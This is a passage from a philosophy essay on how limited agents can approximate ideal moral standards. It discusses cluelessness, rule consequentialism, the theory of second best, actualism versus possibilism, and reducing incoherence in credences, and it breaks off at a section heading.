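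The cancelling argument fails when the evidence is not symmetrical, a situation Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Suppose a donor is considering a charity that prevents deaths from malaria, and she knows roughly how many children it saves. She also has some reason to think that saving them will change the size of the population, but the direction is unclear because parents may respond by having fewer children. Outside aid might strengthen a country's health service, or it might relieve the government of pressure to build one. Because these tendencies are systematic, the donor cannot assume that those favouring the donation cancel those opposing it, and she does not know how to weigh them.

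If she settled on a single probability for each possibility and calculated, the answer would depend on numbers she has little reason to prefer to others. She could instead allow a range of reasonable probabilities. If the foreseeable benefit is 10 units and the long-run effects have an expected value anywhere between −100 and +100, the total lies between −90 and +110. Doubling the benefit moves the range to between −80 and +120, which still includes zero. Even this large extra benefit does not settle the choice, whereas a small one would in the old lady's case.

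Lenman treated cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism. But as Greaves points out, any plausible theory gives consequences some weight, so a deontologist who accepts a duty to help others faces a version of the same problem. The deontologist's problem is less extensive, because a person can usually know whether she is breaking a promise, and a theory that gives promises independent weight offers guidance there that doesn't depend on unforeseeable consequences.

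Faster computers do not remove this barrier. A computer can work out everything that follows from an agent's evidence, but the evidence does not determine which children a short delay will cause people to conceive. In systems where small errors grow, such as the weather, the precision of measurements limits prediction. If errors double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy requires measurements about a thousand times finer, however fast the computer is. Further thought can help somewhat in complex cases, because the donor may have missed an argument that would change her conclusion, but she may equally find another argument for the opposite side.

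## Choosing which approximate rules to adopt

An agent that cannot find the best act in each case can still compare rules in advance, when there is more time. Hare proposed that the best rules for everyday use are those whose acceptance leads people to act closest to how they would act if they could think critically about every case. As Dr Jill's choice of drugs showed, closeness has to be measured by how much value is lost, not by how often people choose the ideal act.

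### Frequency and stakes

Hare's example is the rule of always wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one. Hare thought it was a mistake to reject the rule by fixing on cases where a belt makes things worse, such as by trapping an unconscious driver in a burning car. He thought that novelists and philosophers encourage the same mistake about moral rules. D. H. Lawrence could make the unhappy results of marital fidelity look like everyday events, but readers would also need to know how common they are. Similarly, philosophers can imagine a sheriff who hangs an innocent man and somehow knows that nobody will ever discover the man's innocence, but this case is poor evidence about which principles to teach real sheriffs.

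The percentages are enough to decide whether to always wear a belt only if the belt does about as much harm in each bad collision as it does good in each of the others. Suppose it prevents one unit of harm in each of 95 collisions and adds one unit in each of the other 5. Wearing it then reduces harm by 90 units per hundred collisions. But if it adds 30 units in each of the 5, it prevents 95 units and adds 150, so drivers who always wore belts would do worse than drivers who never did, even though the belt helped 95% of the time. The total harm and benefit are equal when the harm in each bad collision is 19 times the benefit in each of the others.

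Hare allowed for this by telling his audience to weigh the size of the effects against their probability. Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, adds in a footnote that the frequency of right acts settles the question only in the unusual case where the same amount of good is at stake each time. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, compares two decision procedures that each produce a thousand acts. With the first, 990 acts are the best possible and 10 are disasters. With the second, all thousand fall slightly short of the best. If an act that falls slightly short loses 1 unit of good, the second procedure loses 1,000 units in total, and the first loses more whenever each disaster loses more than 100 units.

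Measuring nearness by regret also makes the test easier to use, because we can compare rules without knowing what the archangel would do in every case. Hare's wording suggests that we need that knowledge, but anyone who had it would not need rules. A rule's regret is the value of the ideal acts minus the value of what the rule leads to, so the value of the ideal acts cancels out when we subtract one rule's regret from another's. Researchers can show, for example, that seat belts save lives without knowing the ideal response to any particular crash. Such comparisons partly answer Bergström, who doubted that we have any reason to think our everyday rules usually pick out the best acts. They can give us evidence that one rule is better than another, even if we don't know how close either comes to the ideal. The evidence covers only the effects we can trace, so it does not remove the problem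 of cluelessness.

Hare's test covers all the effects of people *accepting* a rule, including those that don't come from following it. Hooker points out that a rule against taking a special interest in their own children would distress many people, even before they had done anything to obey it. Some might obey only by suppressing their affection, which would be bad for the children too. Teaching a rule also takes time and effort, especially if the rule is complicated or goes against natural inclination. After weighing these burdens and benefits, Hooker arrives at a fairly familiar list. It prohibits assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking, and requires people to take special responsibility for their children and friends. It also requires some general helpfulness, with a limit on the self-sacrifice required. He adds an overriding rule to prevent disasters, which is easy to teach and could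 remove most of the regret from a procedure like the one that led to 990 perfect acts and 10 disasters, provided that the agent can recognise a disaster in time.

The best rules may also depend on who will adopt them. An act consequentialist looks for the rules that would do the most good if a particular person adopted them, so a forgetful person and a meticulous one may need different rules about making promises. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules with the best consequences, looks for one set for everybody. That set will suit some people badly, but everyone will know what to expect of others.

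### When the best disposition leads to a wrong act

Railton describes a man who trains himself to help immediately in an emergency, without stopping to compare consequences. This habit will almost certainly lead him to do some things he would have avoided with more thought. For example, he might drag an injured motorcyclist off the road when, had he thought for a moment, he would have realized that the traffic had stopped and that moving her could damage her spine. He could try to train himself to act fast only when speed matters more than thought, but Railton notes that such refinements have their own drawbacks, and that even the best disposition a person can acquire will sometimes lead him to act wrongly. Still, the man would act rightly in emergencies less often without the habit.

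Unlike the helper, the agent in Railton's other case knows that he is doing the wrong thing. Juan and Linda are married but work in different places and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton supposes that this would do more good, even allowing for Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any damage to the marriage. Juan knows this and could donate the fare instead if he tried, but he goes to see Linda.

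Juan acts wrongly by the act-consequentialist criterion. But to have written the cheque, he would have to be less devoted to Linda, and Railton suggests that he might then do less good over his whole life, perhaps because he would become more cynical and self-centred. If so, Juan ought to have the character he has, even though it leads him to do something he knows is not for the best. Railton claims that nobody with the best character available to Juan would choose to stay at home, even supposing that staying just once would not damage that character.

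The case works only if Juan could have no better character, which Railton merely supposes. Juan might be able to commit a fixed share of his income to Oxfam each year without ever weighing Linda's moods against wells. That could pay for the well and leave his devotion intact. He would still sometimes spend money on Linda that would do more good elsewhere, so Railton's general point holds. But the claim that one's present character is the best available is very convenient for whoever makes it, and Hare's warning about "cooking" applies to it as much as to a convenient lie.

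Several philosophers have objected that a theory is incoherent if it recommends a disposition but condemns the acts that come from it. *Evaluative Non-Integration* (2008) gives the example of a father whose love for his son is best overall but sometimes leads him to help the son when he could have done more for strangers. If we judge both the love and the act by their consequences, we seem to give him conflicting advice. Robert Adams made a related criticism in "Motive Utilitarianism" (1976), quoted in *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020). He doubted that the most useful motives relate to the most useful acts as right motives must relate to right acts in any morality.

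Railton replies by distinguishing when an ethical theory is true from when people should accept it. He imagines a demon who inflicts terrible punishments on humanity unless people reason as Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. But they would do so because of the consequences, so the case is no evidence that the consequentialist criterion is false. Railton adds that critics beg the question if they insist that people must always be able to spread a true moral theory without violating it, since spreading a theory is an act with consequences like any other. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, also defends judging acts, motives and decision procedures separately by their consequences, against what she calls "the inconsistency objection".

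Even the best smoke alarm on the market will sometimes go off when someone burns the toast, because an alarm that never did so would be too insensitive to detect some fires. It can still be the best alarm to buy despite these false alarms. Similarly, Juan can have the best available character and still be wrong to take his trip.

The comparison is incomplete, because Juan can ask what he should do this weekend, and the two judgments give him no single answer. Hooker raises a further difficulty. Act consequentialists usually say that we should blame people only when blaming them does good, so it could be appropriate to blame someone who both followed the recommended procedure and did the right act. Hooker concedes that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive. Railton answers that calling the trip wrong only means that it was not the best act available. That makes the verdict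 easier to accept, but it uses "wrong" in a sense far from the ordinary one, in which a wrong act calls for an excuse.

One could avoid the conflict by changing the criterion. Adams considered the view that we have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand, which would probably make Juan's trip right. Railton rejects this view because such a conscience may demand acts that make things worse, and rule consequentialists who make a similar change are accused of rule worship. An agent that wants to monitor its rules has another reason to keep the original criterion. Under that criterion, the village's missing well is a loss, and if such losses mount up, they are evidence that the disposition is no longer the best one available. If an act is right simply because it comes from the best disposition, the agent needs some other standard to notice the loss.

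### What a simplified model leaves out

To compare rules in advance, an agent needs a model of the situations in which it will use them, and any model simple enough to use will leave something out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, study two kinds of omission. They represent a moral situation as a network of people or groups, with links between those who affect each other directly. An agent can save effort by lumping people together or by not looking very far ahead. The paper uses four quantities:

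- *Breadth* (b) is the number of people or groups that the model treats separately, plus the number of links between them.
- *Depth* (H) is the number of steps ahead for which the agent works out the consequences.
- The *budget* (B) is the most that the agent can spend on reasoning.
- *Regret* is, as before, the value lost by not choosing the best plan, with all later consequences counted.

The cost of using a model is

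Cost = αb + βbH^p

and it must not exceed B. The first term is the cost of representing the people and links. The second is the cost of working out what happens to them, and p (at least 1) determines how steeply that cost rises with depth. Suppose that α and β are both 1, p is 2 and the budget is 1,040. An agent with a model of breadth 10 can look 10 steps ahead. With breadth 40, the same budget allows only 5 steps. When the budget is large, the greatest affordable depth is roughly proportional to b^(−1/p), so with p = 2, four times the breadth means half the depth.

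This formula is optimistic because it leaves out most of the effort of searching for the best plan. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of comparing plans can grow exponentially in the worst case, but they set this aside to isolate the trade-off between breadth and depth.

They illustrate the trade-off with a moderator on a social network of five users: two extremists, two moderates, and a connector through whom all influence between the two camps must pass. Sanctioning a user makes that user less polarised at once and reduces his influence on others, but it also causes resentment, which fades slowly and pushes polarisation back up. The model scores each outcome by how polarised the users are and how much neighbours disagree. Scores closer to zero are better:

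| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. She does not look far enough ahead to see the connector's resentment spread through his links to everyone else. If she looks ten steps ahead, she sanctions only the extremists, which is also the best of the three options when there is no limit on depth. Sanctioning the connector too has a regret of about 0.32, roughly half the total loss under the best option.

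If one works through the model's equations step by step, the ranking of the two sanctions reverses at around the sixth step, so looking further ahead improves her choice suddenly rather than gradually. A moderator who looked four steps ahead instead of two would do about twice as much work and still make the same mistake.

Lumping people together can cause the same regret. If the moderator's model groups the connector with the extremists, she has to treat all three alike, so she can't choose the best option however far ahead she looks. A model with three groups (extremists, connector and moderates) still lets her choose the best option. If we count only links between groups, this model reduces the breadth from 11 to 5 without adding regret. The moderator can safely ignore the difference between the two extremists because the best option treats them alike, but she has to know this before she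 builds the model.

In the paper's model, the agent already knows how good each outcome is and how each act affects the network, so all its regret comes from grouping and from looking only a few steps ahead. Real moderators would have to estimate how much resentment a sanction causes, and if sanctions caused none, the wider sanction would be better at every depth. The model also discounts the future by 10% at each step, so an effect 50 steps away has about half a percent of the weight of an immediate one. This is partly why ten steps are enough. Someone who thinks harm matters equally whenever it happens would have to look much further ahead, and would soon face Lenman's problem of unforeseeable consequences.

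Kanwal and colleagues then suggest that the main ethical theories are strategies for using limited computation, each efficient in different circumstances. Act utilitarians represent many people and add up their welfare. Deontologists use rules to exclude options in advance, which shortens the search. Contractualists, who define right conduct as what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions, consider a few people in depth and judge each plan by how it treats the person who fares worst. Virtue ethicists rely on trained habits and do not look ahead, while care ethicists concentrate on close relationships.

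The paper describes this mapping as a caricature. The mapping is fairly persuasive about habits, since training in advance saves time at the moment of choice, as with Railton's emergency helper, but much less persuasive about contractualism. Suppose one plan would give two people 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another would give them 4 and 3. The first plan has the higher total, but the second is better for whoever does worst. A contractualist of the kind in the model would choose the second plan even with unlimited time and computing power, and so would not be approximating the utilitarian's answer. Similarly, many deontologists would still refuse to kill an innocent person if they could foresee every consequence. A disagreement that would remain if all limits were removed is about the ideal standard. The paper allows that some moral disagreement is about values, but this undercuts its suggestion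 that the theories are not competing accounts of moral truth.

*Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics* defends a more modest claim, addressed mainly to people who are already consequentialists. It compares moral rules to Newtonian mechanics, which is a better guide than quantum theory for someone who has only a pocket calculator to work out where to aim a gun. It also gives a good reason to evaluate rules instead of single acts: the effects of applying a rule many times are easier to estimate and check. For example, it may be impossible to trace the effects of one lie, but much easier to find out whether customers trust a firm that lies routinely. The comparison with physics is weaker on accuracy, because physicists can often calculate the error from using the simpler theory, while ethics, as the post acknowledges, has no comparable account of when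 each approximation is safe to use.

### How detailed the rules should be

Adding exceptions to a rule can bring it closer to the ideal, but it also makes the rule harder to learn. For example, "keep your promises" is wrong when keeping one would lead to someone's death, and adding "unless a life is at stake" corrects this. But nobody could learn a rule with enough exceptions to match the archangel's verdict in every case.

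Hare thought that people can master rules too complicated to put into words, as drivers do, but only up to a point. He also argued that people need general rules, because someone who had learnt only what to do in the precise situations she had already met would be like a driver deciding afresh at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. Hooker adds that every further rule or complication has to be worth the effort of teaching it, so the list should stop growing at some point.

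These limits might suggest that a detailed rule would always be more accurate if only we could learn it. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show that this is false when people have to learn their rules from experience. They use a standard result from statistics:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If many people each learn a rule from their own sample of cases, bias is the difference between the average of their rules and the truth, and variance is how much their rules differ from one another because they saw different cases. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no rule could predict. Simple rules tend to have more bias because they leave out real differences between cases, while detailed rules tend to have more variance because people have to learn more parts from the same experience and mistake some coincidences for patterns.

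Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern they knew. A curve too simple to match that pattern predicted temperatures there better than a very flexible curve that could match it exactly.

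The same thing can happen with a moral rule. Suppose a relief worker has to predict how much good a cash grant will do. There are 20 kinds of household, and the true average benefit varies between them with a standard deviation of 2 points. Results for individual households of the same kind vary much more, with a standard deviation of 6. She can use one average for everyone or a separate average for each kind. If her past cases are spread evenly over the 20 kinds, the errors she can do something about are as follows:

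| Past cases | One average: bias² + variance | Separate averages: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 | 0 + 18 = 18 |
| 180 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 400 | 4 + 0.09 = 4.09 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |

With 40 cases, she has seen only two households of each kind, so one unlucky family can make a category look like a waste of money. The single average is wrong about nearly every kind of household but is still a much better guide than separate averages. Separate averages become slightly better at about 180 cases and clearly better at 400. Noise adds another 36 to every figure.

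Gigerenzer and Brighton report similar results with real data. In 20 studies, researchers compared multiple regression, which weighs all the available evidence, with a rule that looks at one cue at a time and bases the decision on the first one that distinguishes the two options. The simple rule predicted more accurately on average, although it used 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. In another study, managers who treated customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase did better than a sophisticated statistical model. But in an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated to one another, the one-cue rule did worse than a version that ordered the cues more carefully.

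These studies tested predictions that researchers could check, such as which of two cities is larger. They therefore support simplicity in the factual part of a moral rule, such as estimating how much good a grant will do, but have less bearing on how to weigh that good against fairness or a promise. Prediction error also differs from regret. Overestimating a benefit by 5 points makes no difference if the relief worker would have made the grant anyway, but an error of half a point can matter a great deal if it changes her decision about a family in danger.

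Rules that other people rely on also have to be predictable, and some exceptions reduce predictability more than others. If Ann promises to drive Ben to hospital unless she is ill, Ben knows roughly when she might not come, and he can usually find out whether she was ill. If she promises to drive him unless something else would do more good, he can't predict what she will do or check her excuse afterwards. The second exception is closer to the act-consequentialist ideal, but it makes the promise nearly useless to him.

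More experience reduces variance, but it doesn't make a rule easier to remember or predict. A hospital's records may contain enough cases to support a detailed rule that no doctor could have learnt from her own patients, and staff who can look the rule up don't need to memorise it. But if the rule is about when doctors may break a confidence, it may still need to be short, because patients have to understand its exceptions before they decide what to tell their doctor.

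## When a closer approximation gives a worse result

Getting nearer to an ideal does not always help an agent who cannot meet it, and whether it helps depends partly on what "nearer" means. Ann's promise to Ben became nearly useless when she brought it closer to the act-consequentialist ideal. Yet people often assume that such an agent should get as near to the ideal as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common version of this view, in which better human reasoners hold fewer inconsistent beliefs, even though nobody can remove every inconsistency.

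### Three kinds of closeness

An agent can come closer to the ideal by reasoning more as an ideal agent would, by reaching the same verdicts more often, or by losing less value. Suppose 100 people arrive at a hospital with chest pain, and 10 of them are having heart attacks. Keeping a healthy person in overnight wastes 1 unit of good, and sending home someone who is having a heart attack loses 50. An ideal doctor would admit exactly the right ten. The real hospital could send everyone home, admit everyone, or ask a tired doctor to weigh each patient's symptoms against the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the tired doctor misses 5 of the heart attacks and admits 15 healthy people:

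| Policy | Reasons like the ideal doctor? | Right verdicts | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home | No | 90 | 500 |
| Admit everyone | No | 10 | 90 |
| Weigh each patient's symptoms | Roughly | 80 | 265 |

Each policy is closest to the ideal in one of the three ways. The hospital should care most about the value lost, which is the regret used earlier to compare rules. People tend to judge regret by how a doctor reasons or how many diagnoses are correct, because these are easier to observe, but here relying on either would lead the hospital to choose the wrong policy.

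### The theory of second best

A perfectly competitive economy is efficient, in the sense that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one condition of the optimum, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even where it is still possible. So if some markets will always fall short of perfect competition, it is not necessarily best for governments to make the others as competitive as they can. As Lipsey recalls in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had already noticed the problem.

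Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes Amartya Sen's remark that a person who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. This example makes it look obvious that a closer approximation can be worse, because hardly anyone would expect the mixture to be good. Wiens points out that the second-best theorem also covers cases where approximation looks much safer, because small changes in what we choose make only small differences to its value.

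In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey gives the example of an economy that produces three goods, X, Y and Z, which count equally in people's welfare. The government cannot remove a 10% tax on Y, but it can change a tax on Z. In the ideal economy there would be no taxes, and the goods' relative prices would match their relative costs. If the government abolishes the tax on Z, the relative prices of X and Z match their costs, but Y is 10% too expensive compared with both, so people buy too little Y and too much Z. If it taxes Z at 10%, Y and Z have the right relative prices, but both are too expensive compared with X. The best tax on Z is a compromise of 4.8%. If the existing tax on Z is below 9.8%, abolishing it makes people worse off, although it satisfies one more condition of the ideal.

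In the general version, an agent chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ to maximise a value F while staying within a limit G. At the ideal, every pair of goods satisfies

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

where Fᵢ is the value of a little more of good i, and Gᵢ is how much of the limit it uses up. Now suppose something forces a mismatch on one pair, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. Changing the quantity of any other good may now affect the forced mismatch as well as F and G, and the best choice has to take this into account. The conditions for the other pairs therefore change too. They stay the same only under strict separability conditions, which require, roughly, that the goods do not affect one another's value or cost.

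Only obstacles that distort the balance between goods, as the tax on Y does, have this effect. Wiens shows that if circumstances simply fix the amount of one good, the usual conditions still hold among the rest, because the agent can choose the best amounts of those.

The mathematics is not specific to economics, and Wiens applies it to political ideals. He scores imaginary societies by multiplying their freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s), subject to the limit f + e²s² = 1. He concludes that a society that cannot reach the ideal balance between freedom and security should not aim at the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even if it could reach the second balance. His example does not support this conclusion, because both balances reduce to the same equation, f = 2e²s², so a society that misses one also misses the other. Lipsey's tax example is better evidence, because the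 government there could abolish the tax on Z.

### Errors that cancel

A person's mistakes can interact in a similar way. Suppose Carla believes that aid does twice as much good as it does, but she also counts a stranger's good as half as important as her own. The two errors cancel out, so she gives exactly when an impartial and well-informed person would. Then she reads a careful study and corrects her belief about aid. A gift that would take 60 units of good from her and bring a stranger 100 now seems worth only 50 to her, so she refuses, and the world is 40 units worse off. She reasons more like an ideal agent than before but makes worse choices. If she had instead overcome her partiality and kept her exaggerated belief, she would have erred in the other direction, for example by giving up 150 units to bring someone 100.

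The value of correcting one of Carla's errors depends on which others remain. Her case is similar in this way to Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, though not strictly an instance of it. Adding an error can even help, as *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* also reports of economies that violate several conditions of the optimum. If Carla cannot stop undervaluing strangers, for example, she may do more good with an exaggerated view of aid than with an accurate one.

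This is a problem for a rule that the philosopher Paul Weirich proposed for limited agents. According to Morton's *Realistic Decision Theory* (2005), a review of Weirich's book of the same name, the rule is that agents should maximise utility after making a reasonable effort to correct the relevant mistakes they can correct. Weirich allows that some mistakes are beyond correction. For example, someone may take trains because of an irrational fear of flying and then discover that trains really are comfortable, which gives her a good reason for her preference. But if Carla can correct her belief about aid and cannot overcome her partiality, the rule requires her to make the correction that makes her choices worse.

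Weirich could reply that a rational decision may still turn out badly. He distinguishes what an agent should decide, given her remaining mistakes, from whether that decision counts as fully rational. This reasonably defends the rule as an account of rationality, but it gives Carla no reason to expect that following the rule will reduce her regret.

Morton also doubts the rule because correcting mistakes and then maximising may take more time and effort than a shortcut. Weirich answers that the calculation should include the time and effort of deciding, but Morton points out that the best option might then be to give up calculating, perhaps for life. An agent may also be unable to tell which of her mistakes she can correct, or how much time and effort that would take. Morton thinks such an agent "looks a lot like you and me".

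Carla can keep her accurate belief and still make good choices, provided that she knows about her partiality and roughly how strong it is. If she knows that she counts strangers at half their importance, she can make it a rule to give whenever the benefit seems to her worth more than half the cost. The gift that seems worth 50 passes this test, because half its cost is 30.

### Professor Procrastinate

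Morton also warns that people who follow an ideal theory may do something that will turn out badly unless they then do something else that is too hard for them. He thinks "What would Jesus do?" is often a bad question for this reason, because Jesus could expose himself to temptations that other people should avoid.

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome (Chung, 2019, *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*).

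Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If there is a 20% chance that the professor will write, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, which is less than 5. Accepting is better only if the chance is above 50%. Yet accepting is the first step of the ideal plan, so a professor who tried to do as much of that plan as he could would accept.

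Philosophers disagree about what he ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as one over whether facts about how people would freely act help determine their obligations. Actualists, such as Jackson and Pargetter, think these facts do. They judge each option by what would happen if the agent took it, so they say he ought to decline. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he is able to carry out.

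Actualism seems to give him duties that he cannot fulfil together. Declining is better than accepting, so he ought to decline. But accepting and writing is the best whole course of action, so he ought to do that as well. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he ought to decline only because he would not write. If he did accept and write, this would no longer be true, so he would not have violated any duty to decline. He can therefore do everything he ought to do. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes another passage, in which they separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare, and say that the right set to compare depends on what one is asking.

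This makes actualism consistent, but possibilists can still object that it lets people escape duties through their own faults, since a lazier professor would have fewer duties. They can also accept that a friend should advise him to decline, because the friend may be trying to prevent the worst outcome rather than to describe everything the professor ought to do.

The actualist's advice is better for choosing a decision procedure. When the professor answers the invitation, he can decide whether to accept, but he cannot yet determine whether he will be writing three months later. He therefore has to predict his own conduct as he would predict someone else's. The possibilist is right that the professor could do better and may deserve criticism if he doesn't, but accepting will not make him more diligent.

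The professor could abuse the actualist's advice by persuading himself that he would never finish a review he does not want to write. His record is better evidence than how he feels about this one, so if he wrote two of the last ten reviews he agreed to write, 20% is a fair estimate of his chance of writing it. He may also be able to improve his chances. If promising the editor a draft within a week would raise them to 70%, accepting with that promise would be worth 7, and he should accept.

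### Making beliefs less incoherent

Some ideals can be approached by partial steps that are guaranteed to help. Many philosophers think that a rational person's credences, or degrees of belief, should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. No human's credences are fully coherent, but Julia Staffel argued in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that it is still better to be less incoherent. She identifies what makes coherence valuable and looks for ways of approaching it that bring increasing amounts of that value.

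In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek gives the example of Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails, though the two should add up to 1. This makes him vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that he considers fair but on which he is certain to lose. He thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, and likewise for tails. If he sells both bets, he takes in 40 cents and has to pay out a dollar however the coin lands. He loses 60 cents on total stakes of two dollars, or 30 cents per dollar staked.

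His credences are also less accurate than they need to be. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If the coin lands heads, Joshua scores (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.68, and he scores the same if it lands tails. Lower scores are better. The nearest coherent credences, measured by squared distance, are 0.5 and 0.5:

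| Credences in heads and tails | Inaccuracy if heads | Inaccuracy if tails | Sure loss per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0 |

If Joshua moves towards 0.5 and 0.5, he becomes more accurate however the coin lands, even if he stops halfway. Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved a much more general result in 2017. A person who moves every credence the same fraction of the way towards the nearest coherent set becomes less incoherent and is certain to become more accurate. This holds if we measure inaccuracy with a suitable score and measure distance in the way that matches it, as squared distance matches the Brier score. The score must be convex and continuous, add up over individual beliefs, and lead anyone with coherent credences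 to expect her own to score best.

Other ways of reducing incoherence don't guarantee this. Moving to 0.1 and 0.8 removes most of Joshua's incoherence and most of his sure loss, but makes him much less accurate if the coin lands heads. The distance measure also matters. If we add up the absolute changes in his credences instead of the squared changes, 0.2 and 0.8 are as near to his starting point as 0.5 and 0.5, with a total change of 0.6 in each case, but only the move to 0.5 and 0.5 is certain to improve his accuracy.

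Reducing sure loss is easier than improving accuracy. In this example the loss depends only on how far the sum of the two credences is from 1, so raising either credence reduces the loss until the sum reaches 1. With more beliefs, the result also depends on how one adjusts for the size of the bets. Staffel (2015) compared several measures in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* and favoured one based on sure loss, together with a corresponding measure of distance.

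A guaranteed improvement may not be the best one available. Konek supposes that Joshua knows the coin has only a 20% chance of landing heads. Joshua should then move to credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails. His expected inaccuracy would be 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the guaranteed improvement. He would, however, be less accurate than before if the coin landed heads.

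The guaranteed route can also lead Joshua to worse decisions. Suppose one bet pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With his original credence in heads, he chooses the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average given the coin's true chances. When that credence rises to 0.5, he is more accurate and no longer exposed to sure loss, but he switches to the first bet, which is worth only 3.8 on average.

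Konek concludes that safety from sure loss is a poor measure of how well someone's credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe from sure loss. He thinks Staffel's strategy would work with a small change, which is to measure directly how well credences guide decisions. If this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve credences on both measures.

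### When moving closer helps

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, suggests that the best achievable state is also the one closest to the ideal under three conditions. We describe each state by how much it contains of the things that are good in themselves, a state's value is the sum of the values of these goods, and more of each good is always better.

Schwarz's conditions do not guarantee that a state closer to the ideal is better. Suppose the ideal contains 10 units of each of two goods, and a unit of the second is worth three times as much as a unit of the first. One achievable state has 10 units of the first good and 6 of the second, so it is 4 units from the ideal. Another has 5 and 10, so it is 5 units away. If a unit of the first good is worth 1, the nearer state is worth 28 and the farther one 35. We could weight each shortfall by its value,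 but then closeness would just mean low regret. The conditions do guarantee that an agent makes things better by gaining some of one good without losing any of the others.

Accurate beliefs and impartial feelings are valuable largely because of what they lead people to do, and their effects on action interact, as Carla's case shows. An agent who does not know how they interact may be unable to tell whether a step towards the ideal will help. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers in this position should satisfy the ideal condition anyway. Suppose the ideal setting of some policy is 0, but because of problems elsewhere the best setting is now either −2 or +2, each equally likely. If the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting, the loss from staying at 0 is certain to be 4. The loss from moving to 1 is either 1 or 9, an average of 5.

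Lipsey replies that the same reasoning favours leaving things as they are, whatever the current setting. If the policy is now at 3, and the best setting is equally likely to be 1 or 5, staying loses 4, while moving to 0 loses 13 on average. The two arguments rest on different assumptions about the best setting. Ng's is persuasive if that setting is probably near the ideal, and Lipsey's if it is probably near current practice, for instance because people have adjusted their practice over time to make up for other faults.

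Lipsey recommends that economists choose narrower aims than the welfare of a whole community, such as placing a bridge where it will most reduce traffic congestion. The relevant interactions are then few enough to investigate. Similarly, the hospital can compare two admission policies by how many heart attacks each misses and how many beds each wastes.

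## Deciding when to question a rule

A hospital can compare admission policies in advance, but a doctor who applies the chosen policy may still meet a patient for whom it seems wrong. She can follow the policy anyway, or stop and work out what would be best for this patient. Stopping every time would lose the time that the policy was meant to save, but if she never stops, she will follow it even in exceptions, the cases where the rule conflicts with the ideal standard. Hare thought that the right moment for critical thinking depends on each person's powers, but he took the question no further. In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks offer a more general answer that draws on models of decision-making from cognitive science.

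### Two decisions

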